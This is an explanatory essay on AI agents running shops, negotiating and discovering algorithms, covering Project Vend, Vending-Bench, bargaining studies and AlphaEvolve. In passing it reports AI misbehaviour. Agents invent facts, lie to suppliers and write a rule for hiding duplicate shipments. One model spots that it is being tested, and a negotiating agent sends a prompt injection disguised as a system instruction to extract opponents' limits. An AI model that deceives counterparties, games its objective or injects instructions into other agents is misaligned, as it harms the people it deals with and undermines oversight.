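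It also invented facts. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. On March 31 it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It recovered after writing in its notes about a meeting where Anthropic's security staff had explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never happened, so an agent's notes can preserve what it made up along with what it learned.

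Customers easily talked Claudius into discount codes and free goods. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. With the discount, an item bought for $2.40 and priced at $3 sells for $2.25. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. One agent sold credit at its discounted "Happy Hour" price, in effect borrowing from customers at a very high interest rate.

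### Checklists and a chief executive

The second phase went better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Its stock list showed what each item had cost, and it had a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything.

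Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. When a customer requested a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and the delivery times it promised grew longer, but both became more realistic.

A supervising agent called Seymour Cash helped much less. Cash acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on financial requests. It turned down over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some nights Cash and Claudius drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

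This is reasonable evidence that the checks helped more than this particular supervisor did, but Anthropic did not test them separately. The models, tools and instructions all changed over the same period, and employees grew tired of haggling. A supervisor built on a different model might have been stricter. Anthropic also added an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise. It did well, and Anthropic partly credits its clearly separate role.

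Cash restricted discounts but allowed more refunds, so a fixed rule about discounts alone could easily fail in the same way. A weekly limit on the total value of discounts, refunds, credits and gifts would prevent this, although somebody would still have to decide which customers deserved the money.

Claudius remained easy to fool. One employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that the Journal's agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of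 wine and a live fish, and went broke.

### A real shop and a real café

By the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs announcement. In his conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said his team came to consider vending machines too easy. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and a café in Stockholm. The agents in charge advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired people.

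The shop's agent, Luna, told Sherwood News that it handles hiring, buying and pricing, with a board of advisers at Andon Labs. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists decisions that no person approved first, including orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules. When a checkout tool broke, Luna passed the problem to the board.

AI Engineer (2026), which organised Petersson's talk, published the shop's figures for March 4 to June 22. The bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612. The shop made 512 sales, fewer than ten a day, for $17,194 in revenue. Running the AI cost $15,744, or 92 cents per dollar of revenue, not counting rent, wages or stock. The local news site SFGATE visited in September, and the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised its findings as no customers, nothing useful and fast losses. The losses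 don't show how much Luna's management was to blame, because a person paying the same rent might also have lost money.

The café's agent, then running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, spent $15,000 with suppliers while making only $9,000, AI Engineer reports, although the title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) suggests a good start. The agent also once agreed to a 99% discount. Results improved modestly after Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, but Petersson warns against reading much into this, because Gemini ran the café during the unusual demand that followed the opening publicity. GPT-5.5 was harder to manipulate, but it also refused an influencer who offered publicity to 17,000 followers in return for something free, a deal Petersson thought might have been worth making.

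Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is even more open-ended. Models invent their own businesses and run them in the real world. The 15 businesses on its page in early December 2026 had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. These figures are weak evidence of how good the ideas were, because the businesses are so new.

### The simulated year

A real shop cannot repeat a month with a different manager, so Andon Labs also uses simulations. In the original benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but performance often deteriorated over a long run. According to Steel.dev, which catalogues agent benchmarks, agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. One Claude model decided that someone had hacked its bank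 account and tried to contact the FBI. The breakdowns were not clearly linked to how full the model's context was, and the agents already had unlimited external memory, so more room for notes would probably not have solved the problem.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten consecutive days. Sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs. The scores below are from September 2026, and several come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

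| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,300 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led its main rivals with about $8,000. Small gaps in the table may be chance, since Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's average. The top score also leaves plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times what Astra made.

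The best agents now keep working steadily through the year, and their failures differ from the early meltdowns. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, as 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Its orders were too small to get wholesale prices. It also recalled text about the benchmark and identified bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as possible parts of a test. It was partly right, so its score is a doubtful guide to how it would run a real shop.

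Other models make money dishonestly. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, and that Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. A rule that an agent writes for itself can thus make misconduct routine. The instructions reward only the final balance, which left a gap in the specification that these agents exploited. Astra earned the most without lying, so the dishonesty was unnecessary.

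*AutoVend* (2026) points out that a final balance is little help in explaining why an agent succeeded. It lists newer benchmarks that cover online shops and a supermarket, some of which trace gains and losses to particular actions. *AutoVend* scores agents on separate parts of the work at each vending site, which is more useful for identifying the parts a program could take over.

### Reordering by rule

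Restocking a regular product is the easiest part of a shop to freeze. The shop places an order whenever its stock, including anything already on the way, falls to a level called the reorder point:

reorder point = daily demand × delivery days + reserve.

Suppose a shop sells four cans of a drink a day, delivery takes five days, and the owner wants a reserve of eight cans. The reorder point is 4 × 5 + 8 = 28. If the shop orders a week's supply each time, also 28 cans, an average delivery arrives when eight cans are left and brings the stock to 36. Claudius had room for about 40 of each product, so this rule would have fitted its shop.

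The reserve covers chance variation in sales. If customers arrive independently, sales over five days average 20 cans with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so the shop sells more than 28 cans before a delivery only about 3% of the time. With one order a week, it runs out fewer than twice a year. But if a supplier starts taking ten days instead of five, the 28 cans last only seven days on average, and the shelf stays empty for three.

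A program can adjust the rule by averaging recent sales and delivery times, which makes it a simple fixed learner. Its designer has to make sure that it averages sales only over days when the drink was in stock. If the drink was out of stock for 7 of the last 28 days and sold 84 cans on the other 21, demand was still four a day, but dividing 84 by 28 gives three. The reorder point then drops to 23, and the shop runs out more often, which lowers the estimate again.

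An agent can make the same mistake. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it answered, according to Petersson, that the café made no sales outside those hours, but the café had never been open at any other time. A designer who anticipates this error can correct it once in a program, whereas an agent may repeat it in a form nobody expected.

The reorder rule does not check whether a product is worth selling, so it would have restocked both Claudius's metal cubes and its soft drinks. It also cannot choose a replacement for a bankrupt supplier or determine whether a customer who wants a refund is lying.

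### Does the checklist do the work, or the agent using it?

The success of Anthropic's required checks has two plausible explanations. Much of what looks like a shopkeeper's judgment may be a list of checks that a designer could write down once and build into ordinary software. Or the checks may help only because an agent reads each message and recognises which ones apply.

Several improvements in Project Vend are easy to turn into software. A checkout can reject any price below cost, and an ordering system can refuse to buy a special item until the customer has paid. Such software would have prevented the losses on metal cubes, whatever customers had talked Claudius into. The written instructions were weaker, because an agent can forget an instruction or let a customer talk it out of following one.

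Luna's first dismissal of an employee illustrates the difference. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy and needed a reminder. Tracking lateness did not require an agent, since a time clock could have counted the late arrivals and raised an alert after the third. Deciding whether to dismiss the worker was less mechanical. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports that Luna gave repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, and that people then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

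A price check can miss legal problems, as a contract for onions shows. An employee asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large January purchase. Cash looked up suppliers, found prices of 50 to 80 cents a pound, and proposed 65 cents for 400 pounds, with one side paying the other if the market price differed. The agents' research missed that American law has banned onion futures since 1958, and another employee had to point this out.

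A designer would not think to put onion futures on a checklist, but a broader rule might still have worked: sell only goods, at or above cost, for payment in advance, and send everything else to a person. That rule would have excluded the onion contract and the offer of a security job without anyone foreseeing either. A shop loses one sale when it refuses an odd request, so frequent refusals are far more practical for a shop than frequent stops are for a driverless car. A shop following the rule would still lose some good business, including deals like the influencer's offer.

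A direct way to separate the explanations is to run the shop without an agent. Customers would choose a product on a form, and a program would look up its cost, add a margin, collect payment and refuse anything unusual. If this shop earned nearly as much as one run by an agent with the same checks, the checks would account for most of the agent-run shop's profit. A less drastic test would keep the checks and substitute a weaker model. If profit then fell sharply, the stronger model had been supplying judgment that the checks lacked.

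An owner could also log every case in which the agent departed from a procedure and add up the results. Claudius's departures from its own no-discount plan were the kind that a program should prevent, but if an agent's departures usually made money, freezing the procedure would lose that income. The owner should also invite people who know the checks to try to defeat them, as the reporters did, because friendly customers reveal little about how well a shop detects fraud.

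Andon Labs has a method that makes such comparisons practical. It copies a real business's history up to a chosen moment, then simulates what follows as many times as needed. Petersson describes using it to replay a moment when a listener asked one of the company's AI-run radio stations for a song associated with Nazi marching. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of 25 trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A shop owner could use the same method to send one week of shop messages to an agent with the checklist, an agent without it and a program with no agent. Testing for rare frauds would take many more than 25 trials, because a manager that fell for a trick 11% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 25.

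Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, though, and suppliers are an even harder case because they can adapt to a fixed rule. A fixed reorder point works because cans of drink do not respond to it, but a wholesaler who notices that a buyer always accepts any price below $1.50 can charge $1.49.

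## Negotiation

In some contests a player can publish a fixed strategy and still not lose by it on average, even though bargaining seems to need judgment throughout. Each side has a reason to work out the other's rule, as the wholesaler charging $1.49 did, and clients often don't know what they want until they see an offer.

### Poker strategies that an opponent may read

These are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses among the three throws at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who knows the method. If both play this way, they are in equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

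A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does on average than equilibrium play against the opponent best suited to beat it. If a rock-paper-scissors program throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always throws paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, so the program's exploitability is 0.1 per game.

In 2015 a team at the University of Alberta announced that it had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with two players and fixed bet sizes. A player can face about 3.2 × 10^14 different decisions. The team's program played against itself and kept a running total, for every decision, of how much more each alternative would have won. It then favoured the actions with the largest totals. After 1,579 rounds, which took 200 computers 68.5 days, the resulting strategy, Cepheus, had an exploitability (average loss to a perfect opponent)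 of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing any shared cards. A perfect opponent could play 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years and still have about a one in twenty chance of being behind.

The team let the public inspect the strategy and play against it online. Among visitors who played at least 500 games, even the top fifth lost an average of 0.087 big blinds per game.

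Older poker programs lost only small amounts to each other and to Cepheus, but many were highly exploitable. A good record against ordinary opponents is therefore poor evidence of how a strategy would do against someone who had studied it. An unbeatable strategy also gives up some profit, just as a rock-paper-scissors player who throws at random only breaks even against somebody who always throws rock.

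No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has far too many situations for a table that lists a strategy for each one. Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon program that beat four leading professionals in 2017, began each hand with a strategy computed in advance. Later in the hand, it searched for a more detailed strategy for the current situation. Each night it also filled gaps in its stored strategy that its opponents' bets had exposed. A frozen tool could do the search during play, because the search followed a fixed procedure, but the overnight repairs amounted to a new release of the tool every day. Pluribus, a 2019 program that also combined a stored strategy with search, beat professionals in six-player games, although no theorem guarantees that such a strategy is safe with more than two players.

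### Why bargaining loses the guarantee

In a zero-sum game, opponents can hurt a player only by helping themselves, and an equilibrium strategy limits how much harm they can do. A buyer and a seller, by contrast, can both gain from a deal and both lose if they fail to make one.

Suppose two firms make simultaneous demands and can share a gain of 100 only if those demands add up to no more than 100. Any pair that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, such as 50 and 50 or 60 and 40. If one firm demands 60 and the other 50, they get nothing, even though each demand is part of some equilibrium.

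Adding a third party makes the problem harder. If three firms divide 100 by majority vote, two of them may agree on 50 each. The excluded firm can then offer one of them 60 and keep 40. Whatever the division, some pair can always do better by making a new deal, so a firm's best move depends on which partners are available and what they expect.

Theorists can recover a single answer by adding assumptions. Suppose two sides take turns making offers, and each refusal shrinks the gain to a fraction d of its size. The side making the offer must leave the other as much as it could get by refusing and making the next offer. If v is the proposer's share, then

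1 − v = dv, so v = 1/(1 + d).

If two sides take turns proposing how to split a gain, and each refusal shrinks it by 10%, the first proposer gets 52.6% and the other side accepts at once. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) credits this result to Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 work and judges AI agents against it. A program can easily calculate the split, but the calculation requires knowing how much each side stands to gain and how much each loses by delay. Both sides have reasons to hide those facts.

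### Giving way and standing firm

A buyer's program might open at 60 and raise its bid by 2 each round up to 100. A seller whose costs are 70 might accept 80. A seller who knows the rule can wait 20 rounds and get 100, which is worthwhile as long as each round of waiting costs the seller less than 2. Keeping the rule secret protects the buyer only for a while, because a regular supplier can wait once, learn the ceiling and ask for it from the start next time.

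Being predictable can also win concessions. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes a binding bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. A seller who can see the bet and would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale has to settle for that price.

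Posted prices are the everyday version, since shoppers rarely haggle at a supermarket checkout. Suppose the item in the bidding example is worth 100 to the buyer and sellers' costs are spread evenly between 60 and 100. If every seller waits for the top bid, the buyer gains nothing. If the program instead makes a firm offer of 80, half the sellers accept and the buyer gains 20 from each of them, or 10 per seller approached. A firm price of p gains the buyer (100 − p)(p − 60)/40 on average, which is highest at 80. However, sellers with costs between 80 and 100 leave, even though a deal would have benefited both sides.

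A frozen program suits this kind of commitment because nobody can talk it into an exception, whereas customers talked the agent running Anthropic's office shop into selling at a loss. But its refusals must be final. If a manager can approve a higher price, a seller has a reason to hold out for the manager. Passing unusual cases to a person makes most frozen tools safer, but it makes a bargaining tool's threats less believable.

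### Walmart's suppliers

Since 2021, Walmart has used a chatbot from the software company Pactum to bargain with some of its suppliers. The chatbot negotiates for things like office supplies and shopping carts, not for the goods on Walmart's shelves, according to *Negotiating with a robot* from CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. Negotiations took days instead of weeks or months, and procurement costs fell by 3%.

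Much of what the chatbot can do is settled beforehand. ASCM, a supply-chain association, reports that the chatbot's program precisely limits what it may concede on matters such as payment and termination, and that it has reached deals with 68% of participating suppliers. Pactum's language models gather information and identify vendors but do not write new clauses, according to an article on Human Progress. The supplier receives perhaps three options and can accept one or keep negotiating. Pactum says on its product page, *Capture savings*, that clients set the rules before launch and that anything outside them goes to the client's staff.

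The 3% figure is weaker evidence than its repetition suggests. CWI is independent of Pactum, but Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes the same figure to Pactum. None of these accounts compares the chatbot with human buyers working on similar contracts. For many suppliers, though, the realistic alternative is no negotiation. Procurement Magazine (2026), in an interview feature about Pactum, says most companies lack the staff to bargain with the vast majority of their suppliers. A 3% saving is worthwhile in those cases even if an expert could have got 6%. The same article says major contracts and strategic suppliers still need human judgment.

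Companies differ in how much they let the software decide. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart lets AI agree terms without human approval for frequently purchased, low-margin items. At the shipping company Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement. Tim Baarslag, who designs negotiation algorithms at CWI, says that AI has trouble judging what a supplier relationship is worth, or when to concede something now to secure later orders. A program can take account of a relationship if somebody puts a price on it first, but that person still has to make the difficult judgment.

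None of these accounts shows whether suppliers have learned to exploit the chatbot. The poker programs did well until somebody measured their exploitability, so early savings are weak evidence that the chatbot is hard to exploit. Walmart can at least change the chatbot's limits between rounds of negotiation, and a supplier of shopping carts may not bargain often enough to discover them.

### A tournament between fixed instructions

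*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which people designed AI negotiators but could not intervene once the negotiations began. The 253 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and had five days to test and revise their instructions on practice cases. Each agent then negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The competition had produced over 180,000 negotiations by the time of the final publication, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

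The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to prepare for each negotiation by working out its goals, the importance of each issue, the other side's likely priorities and its walk-away point. It reached agreement 81% of the time. It ranked in the top 7% of agents for the value it claimed and in the top 3% for both the joint value it created and the impression it left. Warm agents generally did well because they reached more deals, but they claimed less of the value than colder agents in the deals they reached. Other agents often walked away from a ruthless one called The Art of the Deal.

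Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value, sent opponents a message disguised as a system instruction. It told them to list three offers, ending with their best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. Many agents complied. Their designers could have prevented this by keeping the client's limit in a separate program that accepts or refuses offers, so that the language model never had access to it. An opponent might still infer the limit from a series of refusals.

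The tournament is good evidence that a designer can write down a sound general method in advance. It doesn't show that the method would work without a model to interpret each message. The agents also met as strangers, so none could learn another's habits over repeated deals. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

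### Markets where agents buy and sell

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market of agents with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers were looking for restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find a business that offered every requested item and amenity, at the lowest price. A purchase that lacked any of them was worth nothing to the customer.

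When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of search results made choices worse still. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones.

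A short fixed rule would avoid that mistake: wait until a deadline, discard every proposal that lacks something the buyer needs, and take the cheapest of the rest. Sellers could know this rule without harming the buyer. A lone wholesaler who knows the most a buyer will pay can charge just below it, but if three wholesalers know that the lowest price wins, each has a reason to cut its own. Competition gives the buyer much of the protection that secrecy gives in a negotiation between two parties. The agent would still have to find suitable businesses and understand what they offer. Bansal and colleagues also note that their market was static, so no business adapted to what earlier buyers had done.

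Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a similar market for real belongings. Sixty-nine employees each received $100 and told Claude, in interviews of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then bargained on Slack for a week without consulting them. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, two of which gave some people the large model Claude Opus 4.5 and others the small Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The same person sold a broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku. People hardly noticed the difference, rating the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06 on average on a seven-point fairness scale,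 where 4 meant fair to both sides. If clients can't recognise poor representation, a company would need to compare prices across many deals to detect it.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. The MIT participants' instructions mattered far more, perhaps because they contained a full method worked out over days of testing, while Anthropic's employees mostly chose a tone for their agents.

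### Limits, offers and new terms

These results make more sense if negotiation is split into three jobs: setting the client's limits, making offers within them, and finding new terms that suit both sides.

Software can easily enforce limits on an agent, and even capable agents may need them. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that agents sometimes overspent or made unreasonable deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, concludes that weaker models need an automatic check that each deal is profitable. Deciding what the limits should be is harder. An Anthropic employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, because nothing in his agent's instructions ruled it out. A company that buys shopping carts every year can write good limits in advance, but somebody buying a first house may have to visit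 several before they know what matters to them.

Making offers within known limits is the easiest part of negotiation to freeze into a tool. A simple style works well when price is the only issue. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that, in a contest between five leading models, ambitious opening offers followed by measured concessions beat more accommodating play. The contest included no human opponents, and such a rule becomes less effective once the other side knows how large the next concession will be.

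When a negotiation covers several terms, both sides can gain by giving way on different ones. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials the seller's agent received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. It understood the list but used it to please the buyer, so the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The final terms depended more on the first price proposed than on what the two sides valued. Agreements were no more efficient when agents had to state before each offer what they would give and what they wanted in return.

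Each side's score in that experiment was a sum over the ten terms, so a short program given both sets of weights could find the contract with the highest combined score by choosing the best value for each term separately. Real negotiators don't hand over their weights, so somebody has to infer them from what the other side says and does, and the other side may be bluffing. The models in this experiment, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were also well behind the best.

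When the list of terms is fixed, stronger agents do better. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) used exercises from a business school's negotiation course. In one job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of students captured 87% of the possible joint gain on average, and pairs of GPT-5 agents captured 96%. Adding two fixed components to each agent, one to track what the other side seemed to want and one to plan each round, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75% to 86% but GPT-5 by only one point. A good procedure can make up for much of a weaker model's lack of judgment. It may not make the agent honest, since several leading models lied in about a third of their negotiations.

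The last job, inventing a term that nobody listed, most clearly resists freezing. Suppose a company is selling a small drug developer that is worth 100 to it if regulators approve the developer's drug and 20 if they don't. The company thinks approval is 60% likely, so it values the developer at 68 on average. A buyer could earn 120 with approval or 30 without it, but thinks approval is only 30% likely, so it values the developer at 57. No fixed price suits both. But if the buyer pays 30 now and another 70 on approval, the seller expects to receive 72 and the buyer expects to pay 51, so both expect to gain.

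Once somebody has thought of payment on approval, a program can calculate the amounts, and lawyers can add the clause to a standard list for the next sale. The hard part is recognising that the two sides disagree about the drug rather than the price. There is little evidence that AI agents can do this. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), agents almost always reached some agreement, usually within seven rounds, but routinely missed trade-offs among terms they were already negotiating.

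Diplomacy adds more parties and less certain goals. A government may not know what it can accept until it has tested opinion at home, and its allies' positions change as the talks go on. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026), which includes cases drawn from climate talks, found that no single method was best throughout. The benchmark still needed a score for each party to maximise. The board game Diplomacy, in which seven players form and break alliances, also has one. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of regular players in an online league for the game. Its developers kept its planning close to recorded human play, because a strategy learned only against copies of itself may depend on conventions that people don't share.

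Merger talks have fewer parties, but their goals are also uncertain. Directors may start out wanting to sell the whole company and end up licensing one product, after the other side's questions have changed their view of what they own. Limits written on the first day would have ruled out that deal. It may also take years to learn whether the deal was good, so a designer gets very few chances to test and improve a strategy.

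## Finding algorithms with an automatic grader

A programmer can often find out within seconds whether a new program is faster than the old one, while directors may wait years to learn whether a merger paid off. In research where a program can score the results, an AI agent can try thousands of ideas and hand over only the best. The finished algorithm or proof then works without the agent, which is very close to the original proposal.

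### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve a program by changing its code again and again. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, the search runs as follows:

1. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and a grader.
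2. The system picks earlier programs from its store and shows them to language models.
3. The models propose changes to the code.
4. The system compiles each new program, and the grader runs and scores it.
5. The system adds the best correct programs to its store and returns to step 2.

If the system kept only the highest-scoring program, it could get stuck. A fast program may have no room for improvement, while a slower one with a different design could overtake it after a few more changes. So the system keeps a variety of programs, for example by evolving several separate populations or by keeping the best program of each length.

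AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, also used a language model to search for programs. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, FunSearch evolved single functions, whereas AlphaEvolve can evolve whole codebases.

The models in such a loop can be wrong most of the time. If only one proposal in a thousand is an improvement, the grader discards the other 999, wasting only some computing time. An agent running a shop, by contrast, loses money on each bad idea.

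### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve produced a rule that helps Borg, the Google system that assigns programs to machines. Each program needs both processors and memory, and a machine that has run out of either cannot accept another program. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program needs 4 processors and 14 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, and machine B has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free. On A, the program would leave 4 processors idle with only 2 gigabytes, which is too little for most other work. On B, it would leave 4 processors and 18 gigabytes. A good rule leaves processors and memory in amounts that later programs are likely to be able to use, without information about which programs will arrive next.

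AlphaEvolve searched for such a rule using a simulator of Google's data centres as the grader. The simulator drew on historical workloads, VentureBeat reports. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that by May 2025 the winning rule had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This figure is for live use, so it is better evidence than a high score in the simulator.

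DeepMind also says that because the code is human-readable, engineers can interpret and debug the rule, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. If a short formula keeps choosing badly, engineers can work through it by hand and see which part is responsible. If a neural network scored the machines instead, they would have little to examine except its weights.

The scheduling rule has few of the difficulties that make other tasks resist separation. Its goal can be expressed as a number, and a bad placement wastes capacity without destroying anything. The rule could become less effective on new kinds of workload because the simulator replayed old workloads, but engineers can measure the waste and run the search again.

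AlphaEvolve's products are not always this easy to read. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Users have to rely on measurements like this, as they do with Waymo's software.

### Two algorithms from autumn 2026

Some searches produce a proof instead of a high score. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof about 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science. A 3-SAT instance has n yes/no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition gives required values for three variables and holds if at least one of them has its required value. The problem is to determine whether some setting of the variables meets every condition.

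Trying every setting of n variables takes up to 2^n attempts, which is about a billion for 30 variables and a thousand times more for 40. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) time. A clever algorithm might reduce the exponent, but its running time would still grow exponentially.

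The new algorithms do. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, their running time is at most 2^(K × n × f(n)), where K is a constant and

f(n) = log log n / √(log n).

With logarithms to base 2, f is 1 when n is 2^16, a half when n is 2^256, and about 0.19 when n is 2^4096. Because f keeps falling towards zero, K × f(n) eventually drops below any c that a defender of the hypothesis might choose. Anthropic (2026) reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's model found its algorithm the same day.

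Nobody will use OpenAI's algorithm to solve an actual 3-SAT problem. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it does no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The useful product is the theorem, which shows that arguments assuming ETH or a stronger hypothesis need another foundation. By Anthropic's count, over 800 papers had made such an assumption.

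The second algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If the three possible cables between three towns cost 1, 2 and 3, the minimum spanning tree consists of the first two. An ideal algorithm takes linear time, meaning that doubling the size of the network only doubles the work. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the best earlier algorithm without randomness was slower than this by a factor that grows extraordinarily slowly with the size of the network. A linear-time algorithm that made random choices already existed, but finding one without randomness had been a major open problem for decades.

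Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra), with minimal intellectual intervention from people. The researchers then carefully verified the argument and made it simpler and clearer.

Both algorithms are S-programs in Lehman's sense, which means they are finished once they are correct. No change in the world can make either theorem false, whereas a new disk drive could make one of DEC's rules wrong. Other people can also improve on a theorem without its designer's involvement. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs within two days of OpenAI's announcement. A month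 later, Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

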